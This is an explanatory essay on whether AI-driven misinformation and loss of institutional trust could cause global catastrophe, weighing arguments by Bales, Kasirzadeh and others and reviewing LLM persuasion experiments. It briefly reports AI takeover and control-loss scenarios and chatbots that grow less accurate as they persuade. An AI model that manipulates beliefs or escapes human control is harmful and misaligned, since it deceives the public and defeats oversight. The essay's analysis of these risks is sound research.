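# Could AI-driven social disruption and loss of trust cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe?

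## What exactly is being claimed?

People now often fail to tell text, speech and video made by artificial intelligence (AI) from the real thing. Researchers who study large-scale risks disagree about how much this harms a society's shared knowledge and people's trust in governments, science and the press. Some argue that the damage could be severe enough for societies to mishandle a pandemic, a war or the development of AI itself, with millions of deaths or worse. Others think the damage is real but small, slow or self-limiting.

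The worry is that distrust could make a sound government policy fail in an emergency. In a hypothetical case, a deadly new virus reaches a large city, and the government orders a quarantine. Within hours, a video circulates in which the health minister seems to admit that the outbreak is a pretext. The video is a deepfake, which is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, of something that did not happen. The ministry says it is fake, but many residents already thought the ministry lied, and half the city ignores the order. Suppose each infected person would ordinarily infect three others, and people who obey neither catch the virus nor pass it on. With half the city obeying, each infected person still infects 1.5 others on average, so the epidemic keeps growing. It would stop growing only if at least two-thirds obeyed.

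*Tackling misinformation during crisis*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, says that people are less likely to act together in a crisis if they don't share beliefs about what the crisis is or whether the response works.

### Three claims of different strength

The quarantine story contains three claims, and people often shift from one to the next without noticing. The *harm claim* is that AI makes public information less reliable and lowers trust. The *coordination claim* is that this harm is big enough to weaken the ability of whole countries to make collective decisions. The *catastrophe claim* is that this weakening could cause a catastrophe, or let one happen that society would otherwise have stopped.

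Evidence for the harm claim is easy to find. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) mentions a Briton who put £76,000 into a non-existent fund after scammers faked videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a personal finance adviser. The case is an example of real harm from AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Britain could run a quarantine.

Seger's example of the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, in north-west England, comes closer to supporting the coordination claim. Officials released information slowly, invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and violence against Muslim and migrant communities followed. Seger blames false stories on social media but doesn't show that AI made them, so the riots partly support the coordination claim, and only for false information in general. They barely change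 the case for the catastrophe claim, because the British state kept working throughout.

According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, the literature on global risks counts a single decisive event, several at once, or one connected chain as an existential catastrophe, but not a multitude of independent small events. Ten thousand separate frauds would therefore not qualify unless something linked them. Most versions of the argument propose that lost trust links them, with each fraud leaving people a little less willing to believe the next true warning.

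### How bad is a catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that severely damages human life or welfare across much of the world; tens of millions of deaths would qualify. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold at the loss of 25% of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and calls a 10% loss "global decimation". It acknowledges that these cut-offs are partly arbitrary, with 10% chosen to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25% to mark one that does not.

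In a world of about eight billion people, these thresholds are 10 million, 800 million and 2 billion deaths, so people using different thresholds can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether distrust could be "catastrophic". The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh gives, which is above the lowest threshold but below the other two.

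An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or permanent tyranny. Most global catastrophes would not be existential. For example, Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a quarter to a half of its people.

Civilisational collapse is harder to define. Scholars often describe it as social simplification, in which hierarchies flatten or systems of government break up. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* points out that this definition would count the end of the colonial empires as a collapse, though most people welcome it. *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) instead defines collapse as a civilisation's loss of the ability to maintain essential functions of government, especially security, the rule of law and the supply of basics such as food and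 water. It distinguishes three degrees. In *local collapse*, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world adapts. In a *broken world*, failures are widespread and the surviving states struggle. In *global collapse*, people have abandoned nearly all large cities, no working nation states remain and world population has fallen sharply.

Under this definition, a bitter, suspicious country has not collapsed if its courts and water supply still work. Steel and his co-authors also concede that the cases historians and archaeologists study were local, so any account of how local failures might grow into worldwide ones is somewhat speculative. They were writing about climate change, but anyone who argues that distrust could cause a worldwide collapse faces the same lack of historical cases.

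### Direct cause or risk factor

Lost trust could matter in two ways, and Herbert Lin, an expert on cyber security, has argued for both in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* reports his view that corrupted information amplifies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that information warfare is also an existential threat in its own right. The second argument is much harder to make because disbelief, unlike an asteroid impact, kills people only through something else, such as a virus or a war.

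Most serious arguments are therefore about distrust as a *risk factor*, a condition that makes catastrophes from other causes more likely or worse. The philosopher Toby Ord set out this idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, and explained it in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He measures a factor's contribution as R − R₀, where R is the total existential risk this century and R₀ is what the risk would be without the factor. Ord puts R at about one in six and guesses that removing all chance of war between great powers would cut it by a tenth, so such war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. These contributions overlap, so they need not sum to the total risk.

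The same arithmetic shows why some people take distrust seriously. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. If distrust makes that risk a tenth higher than it would otherwise be, it contributes about 0.3 percentage points, three times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Ord assigns to climate change. But the "tenth" is a made-up figure used for illustration, and the result depends entirely on it.

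Ord has doubts about arguments of this type. If a disaster requires two rare events, each with a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand unless they are correlated. He told his interviewers that he finds it hard to get a large probability from such combinations. This objection seems weaker against distrust than against a double disaster, because trust is already low in many countries and will still be low when the next pandemic starts. It is unclear how much worse low trust would make that pandemic.

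He also worries about the people who use the concept. Almost anything worthwhile, even better education, can be presented as protection against extinction, and people who already care about misinformation have a strong incentive to conclude that it threatens civilisation. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, added that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong, perhaps because each added detail makes a story more vivid, even though it also makes it less probable. The catastrophe claim is a story of this kind under any of the competing causal models.

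Distrust may also be a *latent risk*, Kemp and colleagues' term for a risk that lies dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others. If so, quiet years are weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. A country may seem fine until it has to persuade everyone to stay at home, or people who tell pollsters they distrust institutions may still follow medical advice when they are frightened.

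### Epistemic security

The researchers who have done most to turn this worry into a field of study use the term *epistemic security* for a society's ability to use reliable information when it makes decisions. *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. A country with excellent laboratories can produce such information and still fail to assess it well.

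They name four trends. People who spread falsehoods, on purpose or by accident, can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. Information is so abundant that attention is scarce, and publishers favour eye-catching material over truth. Closed communities that reject unwelcome facts form quickly and last. New technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

Some of these concerns are old. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), written for The Star by one of the report's co-authors, quotes a Dominican friar who complained in 1255 about "the multitude of books" and the shortness of time. Most of the concerns are also about the internet in general. The report came out in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and AI most directly changes the fourth trend in its diagnosis, the difficulty of judging sources. *Exploring epistemic security*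 (2022), by the report's lead author, Elizabeth Seger, similarly says that access to good information has never been better and that the difficulty is in telling trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

The British think tank Demos published the follow-up, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), in January 2026, in partnership with a research centre at the Turing Institute. In September 2025 the organisers had brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to work through four invented crises: a financial crash, a chemical attack blamed on a minority in deepfakes, a legal system that can no longer verify its digital records, and a foreign power that uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage.

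In the financial crash scenario, hostile states spend months undermining confidence in British banks. Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, and propagandists present the thefts as proof of a cover-up. Faked videos of trusted financial figures spread the panic, and banking apps cannot handle the withdrawals. When one bank asks the Treasury for help, the public takes it as confirmation that the system is failing. Seger cites a precedent from 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

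Scenario exercises like this are good for finding weak points, but they can't establish how likely a crash is. There is no precedent for the full sequence, only for the single steps. Seger writes that the crash has not happened only because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned", which could be said of almost any disaster. She also reports that similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of Covid-19 and something like the Southport riots. That deserves some credit, but judging how accurate such exercises are means counting the misses too. The six scenarios behind the 2020 report included "epistemic babble", in which the public entirely loses the ability to tell truth from fiction, and this has not happened in any country. The Demos team used its scenarios to pick out seven areas for action, including local news, digital signatures on genuine content and crisis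 rules for online platforms.

Seger's most interesting argument, in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), is that societies need a rising level of epistemic security to cope with the risks they face. She denies that the present state of public knowledge is especially dire, or that we should expect the threats to it to grow much. If she is right, a country whose public debate is as good as it was in 1990 could still fall short. Her opponents would have to show that today's dangers require no more epistemic security than earlier ones did, or that societies already have more than they need.

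### Trust, and whether it is deserved

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information. *Disinformation* is misinformation spread deliberately to deceive. The Turing Institute paper calls deliberate spreaders "adversaries" and accidental ones "blunderers". A blunderer might be a vaccine researcher whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off an anti-vaccination campaign.

*Institutional trust* is people's willingness to rely on governments, courts, the press, science and similar bodies. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. It differs from disagreement about policy. Neighbours who want different tax rates can still believe each other about a flood, but those who loathe each other's party may not, even if they agree on taxes.

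Trusting an unreliable institution is a mistake, so more trust is not always better. Suppose 80% of people in one country trust a health ministry that hides outbreaks, while 40% of people in another trust a ministry that reports them honestly. The first country has more trust but is in more danger. A journalist who exposed the first ministry would lower trust and help the public. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons think their government is trustworthy, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether the other 57% are misinformed or have judged their government correctly.

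The harm claim therefore requires evidence that people lost trust in sources that deserved it, not just that trust fell after AI arrived. For example, people may doubt a genuine recording because a politician dismisses it as fake (the "liar's dividend"). Deserved distrust can still be dangerous, since a ministry that has lied for years may be right about a virus and not be believed. In that case, the ministry would need to become more honest, and better detection of fakes would help little.

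### Reading the numbers

Experiments in this field report their results in two main ways. One is in *percentage points*, which measure the difference between two percentages. If 40% of people believe a rumour and a video raises that to 44%, the effect is four percentage points, although a headline writer could truthfully call it a 10% increase.

When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the change by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. Suppose trust in the courts runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A very small effect of 0.03 standard deviations is then a shift of 0.6 points, which would move a person from the middle of the population to just past the 51st percentile. A moderate effect of 0.4 is a shift of 8 points, which would move the same person to about the 66th percentile.

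Whether a small effect matters depends on how close a society is to some threshold. If half the residents of the quarantined city obey, a drop of one percentage point in compliance raises the number of people each patient infects from 1.50 to 1.53, and an already growing epidemic speeds up slightly. If two-thirds obey, the same drop raises the number from 1.00 to 1.03, and a steady epidemic begins to grow.

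## By what steps could lost trust end in catastrophe?

It would take many steps for a faked video to lead to millions of deaths. Three academic papers try to describe these steps, and they differ on where in the sequence lost trust causes harm.

### Harms that make each other worse

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause one severe enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. His argument has three premises:

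1. HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. INTERACTION: These harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. CATASTROPHE: The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

HARMS is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power, and he needs only some of them to happen. But these harms can occur and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. His example of a costly cyberattack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It would take roughly 80,000 attacks of that size to reach the $10 trillion threshold that some researchers use.

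INTERACTION therefore has to do most of the work. Suppose a cyberattack alone would do 10 units of damage and a wave of disinformation 5. If the premise is true, the two together do much more than 15, perhaps because a hospital that has lost its records also can't convince patients that its emergency messages are real. Bales proposes a general mechanism for this, which is that some harms weaken a society's capacity to respond to the others. He describes four ways it could happen:

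- AI increases unemployment and inequality, which leads to unrest and weakens the state.
- Dealing with attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and attention. Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and repeated disasters can also leave people too tired and defeated to respond.
- Rich people buy protection, such as private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with most power to fix the problems notice them least.
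- Disinformation leaves people with false beliefs or makes them distrust reliable sources, while society changes too fast for anyone to stay well informed. They then can't agree on what the problems are.

Only the last of Bales's four mechanisms is directly about trust in information, so proof that deepfakes do or don't destroy trust would count for or against only that one. He also accepts that harms can offset each other. For instance, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

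For CATASTROPHE, Bales offers three routes. In *extreme power concentration*, AI's gains go to a few people, companies or countries, autocrats use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep control, and a divided public can't organise to stop them. In *systemic control loss*, competition pushes companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which pursue easily measured targets such as economic output at the expense of human welfare. This resembles the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humans lose influence as AI replaces them. In *AI takeover*, AI systems seize power from a society too disorganised to notice the danger or agree on a response.

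None of these routes involves quarantine. Bales mentions pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote, as another way that weakened societies might come to harm. He doesn't develop the possibility, so his paper gives little support to the claim that distrust could kill millions in a pandemic.

Bales explicitly assumes that AI will become much more capable and widespread, that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for humans to follow, and that AI agents won't have limitless goals. He drops some of these assumptions when he describes the routes to catastrophe, which is reasonable because they describe only how the scenario begins.

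A bigger limitation is that he sets aside AI's benefits to examine the futures in which AI goes most badly wrong. AI might strengthen cyber defence more than offence, help people detect disinformation, or make governments more capable. He acknowledges that a full evaluation would have to show that the benefits won't prevent the harms, which he says he finds plausible but has no space to argue for. He therefore describes a bad future in some detail but says little about how likely it is.

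### Slow erosion, then a trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt disaster, from *accumulative* risks, in which small disruptions build up. Her argument for taking accumulative risk seriously runs roughly as follows:

1. AI causes many disruptions, none of which threatens civilisation by itself.
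2. The disruptions spread between connected systems, especially the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another.
3. Over time, these systems become less able to recover from shocks.
4. A triggering event then causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover, though a healthier society would have survived the same event.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. After years of such problems, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Distrust does most of its damage after the blackout, when people are too divided by years of deepfakes and targeted propaganda to help restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts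 grow into larger wars.

A society could become that fragile without anyone noticing. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures stayed small and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a single shock could bring down many banks at once. Trust might work in a similar way. People who stop believing the health ministry may still believe their family doctor, so vaccination rates hold up and the ministry sees no crisis until people stop believing the doctor too.

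Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread. It gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, since states survived, trade recovered, and vaccines travelled along the same connections as the virus.

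### Making existing dangers worse

Two computer scientists, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest argument. They don't need AI to cause a new kind of catastrophe, or even to improve much:

1. AI already helps to spread false information and deepen polarisation, through search engines, social media feeds and deepfakes.
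2. Whether humanity survives certain dangers depends on large numbers of people acting together on reliable information.
3. AI therefore makes those dangers more likely to end in existential catastrophe.

They call damaged information a *mediating* risk factor, meaning that AI affects other dangers through it, and they name pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The case is clearest for pandemics, because masks, vaccines and quarantines work only if enough people cooperate. Climate change is slower but similar, because the public and politicians have to agree that there is a danger and then on what to do about it.

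The nuclear case is much weaker. In their detailed discussion of nuclear weapons, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attribute the added risk to rivalry between states and to cyberattacks. Their diagram of causes has lines from social media to pandemics and climate change, but none directly to nuclear weapons. That seems right, since a government doesn't need the public's cooperation to launch a missile. Damaged information could still matter indirectly. They argue that a polarised public elects politicians who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against any large danger.

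AI could be one of those dangers. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (working draft, March 2026) that societies need functioning institutions to decide what "safe" AI means and to hold developers to it. If AI weakens those institutions, it also weakens the means of controlling more advanced AI. It could do this without spreading lies. They point out that a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions could overwhelm a government agency even if each one was harmless.

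The three arguments have different implications for a society in which AI destroys most public trust over the next twenty years but no pandemic, war or comparable disaster happens. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, this society is in great danger but has been lucky. If Kasirzadeh is right, it has become so fragile that a long blackout could destroy it. If Bales is right, the catastrophe may already be under way without any shock, as power passes to a few people whom distrustful citizens can't unite to stop.

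Some of the arguments are also easier to test against evidence than others. Researchers can compare how trusting and distrustful populations behaved in past pandemics, but nobody has observed a worldwide collapse or a permanent loss of human control to AI.

### A worked example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the risk depends on each part of the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe shock in the next decade, such as a pandemic far worse than Covid-19, and a 5% chance that such a shock would become a catastrophe in a society with normal levels of trust. The risk of catastrophe is then 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If lost trust doubles the 5% to 10%, the risk rises by half a percentage point, to 1%.

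In general, the added risk is *s* × *c* × (*m* − 1), where *s* is the chance of a shock, *c* is the chance that the shock becomes a catastrophe when trust is normal, and *m* is the number by which lost trust multiplies *c*. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Case | *s* | *c* | *m* | Risk with normal trust | Risk with lost trust | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
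| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Shocks are twice as likely | 20% | 5% | 2 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| Shocks are easier to survive | 10% | 1% | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Lost trust matters a lot | 10% | 5% | 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Lost trust matters slightly | 10% | 5% | 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.05 |
| Lost trust makes no difference | 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

The added risk is proportional to both *s* and *c*, so overestimating either by a factor of two doubles the estimate of added risk. Mistakes about *m* can matter far more. Reducing *m* from 2 to 1.1 cuts the added risk to a tenth, and at 1 the added risk disappears, however dangerous the shocks are. If *m* were 0.9, perhaps because people had stopped believing a ministry that hides outbreaks, distrust would make society slightly safer.

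In the starting case, 5 of every 100 severe shocks become catastrophes and society survives the other 95. To double the risk, distrust must turn 5 of those 95, or one in 19, into catastrophes. If *m* is 1.1, it turns about one in 190 into a catastrophe. Distrust can do this only when the outcome was already close, as in the epidemic that stops growing only if two-thirds of people obey a quarantine. It would make little difference with a virus so mild that almost any response would contain it, or so contagious that none would.

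The calculation leaves out the possibility that distrust makes shocks more likely as well as harder to survive. If distrust raised *s* from 10% to 15% and also doubled *c*, the risk would be 1.5%. The risk also accumulates over time. A 0.5% risk per decade amounts to about 4.9% over a century, and a 1% risk to about 9.6%, although trust would have to stay low throughout to produce the second figure.

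Accounting for other omissions could lower the estimate of AI's effect. The multiplier covers all lost trust, whatever its cause. If AI causes only a fifth of the loss, and the effect is proportional, AI adds 0.1 percentage points in the starting case instead of 0.5. Governments could also use AI to handle shocks better, which would lower *c*.

### When does a loop run away?

A small loss of trust could grow into a large one through a *feedback loop*, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. In Bales's example, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment. Unemployment makes people feel alienated, and this makes them more receptive to disinformation. In Kasirzadeh's example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more surveillance.

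Whether a loop ends in disaster depends on how much damage each round does compared with the one before. Suppose a scandal over deepfakes lowers trust in the news by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and each round of the loop does half as much damage as the last. The losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 4 points. If each round does nine-tenths as much damage as the last, the losses add up to 20 points, which is serious but still limited. If each round does 1.1 times as much, the losses keep growing, and after ten rounds trust has fallen by about 32 points.

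If each round's loss of trust is *r* times the previous one, an initial loss *d* grows to a total of *d* ÷ (1 − *r*) when *r* is below one, and grows without mathematical limit when *r* is one or more. In practice the growth must eventually stop, because trust can't fall below zero, but it might do great harm before then.

A loop that will die out can look much like one that won't. After three rounds, trust has fallen by 5.4 points if *r* is 0.9 and by 6.6 points if *r* is 1.1. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish the two. Evidence that trust is falling, or even that each fall causes another, is therefore weak evidence of a runaway process.

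Long loops also tend to be weaker than they sound. Bales's loop has four links, and its overall ratio is the four link strengths multiplied together. If each link passes on 80% of the damage, the ratio is about 0.41, and an initial loss of 2 points grows to about 3.4. Losses would keep growing without limit only if some links magnified the damage enough to make up for what is lost at the others. Bales doesn't estimate the link strengths.

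Research on social media offers some evidence about loops of this type. People choose media that fit their views, and the media then strengthen those views, which communication researchers call a reinforcing spiral. Although *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues for studying accumulative harms from AI as seriously as sudden disasters, it notes that these spirals don't always escalate, because other experiences and social conditions can weaken them.

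Loops can also work in the other direction. A person fooled by one fake becomes warier of the next, a newspaper gains readers by being reliable, and voters demand new laws. Such corrections lower *r*, but AI might weaken them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens submit demands, institutions decide, and citizens respond to the results. If AI floods an agency with submissions, or makes its decisions too opaque to challenge, mistakes will last longer. Nobody has measured the overall ratio for trust in any country, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback mechanisms and test the models against historical data and experiments.

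### Is this a sound way to argue?

Experiments support Robert Wiblin's suspicion that extra detail makes an unlikely story more appealing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes one in which 68% of people thought that President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut funding to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The combination cannot be more likely, because whenever both happen, the first happens too. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes hacked refrigerators, rival digital currencies and a failed attempt at a universal basic income. She offers the scenario as an illustration, and its vividness is not evidence that it will happen.

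Sceptics can misuse this point. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, cites the forecast as an example of how dividing an event into many stages can make it look too unlikely. His main advice, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is to estimate the chance of each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Six independent stages with a 50% chance each have a combined chance of about 1.6%. If success at the first stage raises the chance of each later one to 80%, the combined chance is about 16%.

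This matters for lost trust because the stages are related. Where people have stopped believing the health ministry, they are more likely to ignore the courts and the electoral commission too. The arguments also offer alternative routes to catastrophe. Bales's three don't all have to happen, so their probabilities partly add up. But inventing more routes can inflate an estimate, just as inventing more stages can shrink it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument is least affected by these problems, because it has few steps and the dangers at the end of it already exist.

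Another objection is that no evidence could count against the accumulative story, because its supporters can treat failing institutions as confirmation and say that damage is still building up out of sight in working ones. Kasirzadeh considers a related complaint, that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. This reply is weak because a model that can fit any outcome predicts nothing. Her better answer is to monitor for warning signs that researchers would specify in advance.

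Vredenburgh's comparison with banks suggests a way to do such monitoring. Since the financial crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden loss. Researchers could test trust similarly by watching how societies cope with medium-sized shocks such as floods, blackouts and local epidemics. If societies are becoming more fragile, they should take longer to recover from shocks of the same size, and official warnings should change fewer people's behaviour. If neither happens after years of heavy AI use, the accumulative story becomes less likely.

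Li and colleagues explain why even good monitoring would leave room for disagreement. If someone becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Researchers need to name a specific harm in advance, follow the same people over time and compare them with a suitable comparison group. Li and colleagues say that the difficulty of measuring accumulative harm is not evidence that the harm is absent, but it isn't evidence that the harm is present either.

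The most damaging objection seems to be that societies adapt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe societies that slide towards disaster while hardly anyone resists. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

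Jedlička overstates his case in saying that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but argues that the capacity for self-correction shrinks over time. She assumes this decline more than she demonstrates it, so most of his criticism stands. His criticism is not especially reassuring, though, because the resistance he expects could include violent conflict, which might itself be the disaster. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people lived through. Societies have usually adapted to new technology, but a society destroyed by its failure to adapt would have no one left to study the danger.

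Bales answers demands for proof by comparing his work to NASA's mission planning. Engineers don't have to prove that a part will fail before they study the possibility. They look for failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention. This is a fair defence of doing the research, and Bales claims little more, since he says he hasn't established that the risk calls for mitigation. But NASA can test a valve thousands of times to estimate how often it fails, and nobody can do this with a civilisation. Plausible stories are also easy to come up with for opposite effects. AI could damage trust and could also help people check facts, and we can't tell from plausibility alone which effect will be larger.

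Some people would appeal here to the *precautionary principle*, roughly the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that what the principle rules out depends on how they group their choices. If 1,000 uses of AI each add a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve every one, because each risk is tiny and the benefits are real. A regulator who considers them together will see a total risk of about 1% and may refuse, and the principle doesn't settle which regulator is right.

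### The links that need evidence

The case for catastrophe through lost trust depends on five factual claims, and evidence could weaken any of them:

1. AI makes people believe false things, or makes them doubt sources that deserve their trust. Experiments can test this directly.
2. The effect is large and lasting outside the laboratory, and AI causes it. Elections and the history of social media are the closest available tests, although many other things affect trust at the same time.
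3. People who distrust institutions behave differently in an emergency, and the difference changes how many people die. This claim determines most of the multiplier *m*, and past pandemics and wars bear on it.
4. Societies fail to correct the problem. Countries that have functioned for decades with little trust would count against this, as would AI tools that make people better informed.
5. The failure spreads across much of the world, and for an existential catastrophe it must also be permanent. There are no past cases of this, so any estimate has to rely on models and expert judgement.

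## How far can AI change what people believe?

Campaign adverts, phone calls and doorstep visits seem to have almost no effect on which candidate people choose in American general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments, which test messages on voters during real campaigns, and found an average effect of zero. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero.

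They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuade voters when the candidate takes unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spends heavily on finding persuadable voters. Campaigns can also change people's minds long before election day, but the effect fades, so researchers detect it only if they measure it immediately. The second exception matters for research on AI because most experiments measure opinions within minutes of a conversation, and human campaigners can also produce effects under those conditions.

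### A single conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers had told the model to argue for one side. The statements covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their average rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

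The average effect was 9.4 points, which could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

The researchers also varied how the chatbots worked, to find out what made them persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of the same commercial model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
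| Instructions to use many facts, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The last row shows that no method of personalising the arguments added as much as one point. The researchers gave some models the user's reasons for their opinion, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The result is surprising because many people fear that AI will work out each person's weak spots. People seem to respond to much the same arguments, although nobody in these experiments had spent months confiding in the chatbot.

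*Post-training*, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from huge amounts of text, mattered much more. Hackenburg's team trained a second AI system to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then produced at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second system picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore wouldn't need the most advanced models. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

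The model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o this fell to 62% with the fact-heavy instructions, compared with 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation. Six or seven of those claims (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

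The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. This is slightly reassuring, since honest persuaders are not at a disadvantage, but a chatbot arguing for a sensible policy could still leave people with several new false beliefs.

Much of the change in opinion wore off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

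### Voters and expert persuaders

Opinions about candidates are often harder to change than opinions about policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in earlier elections. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

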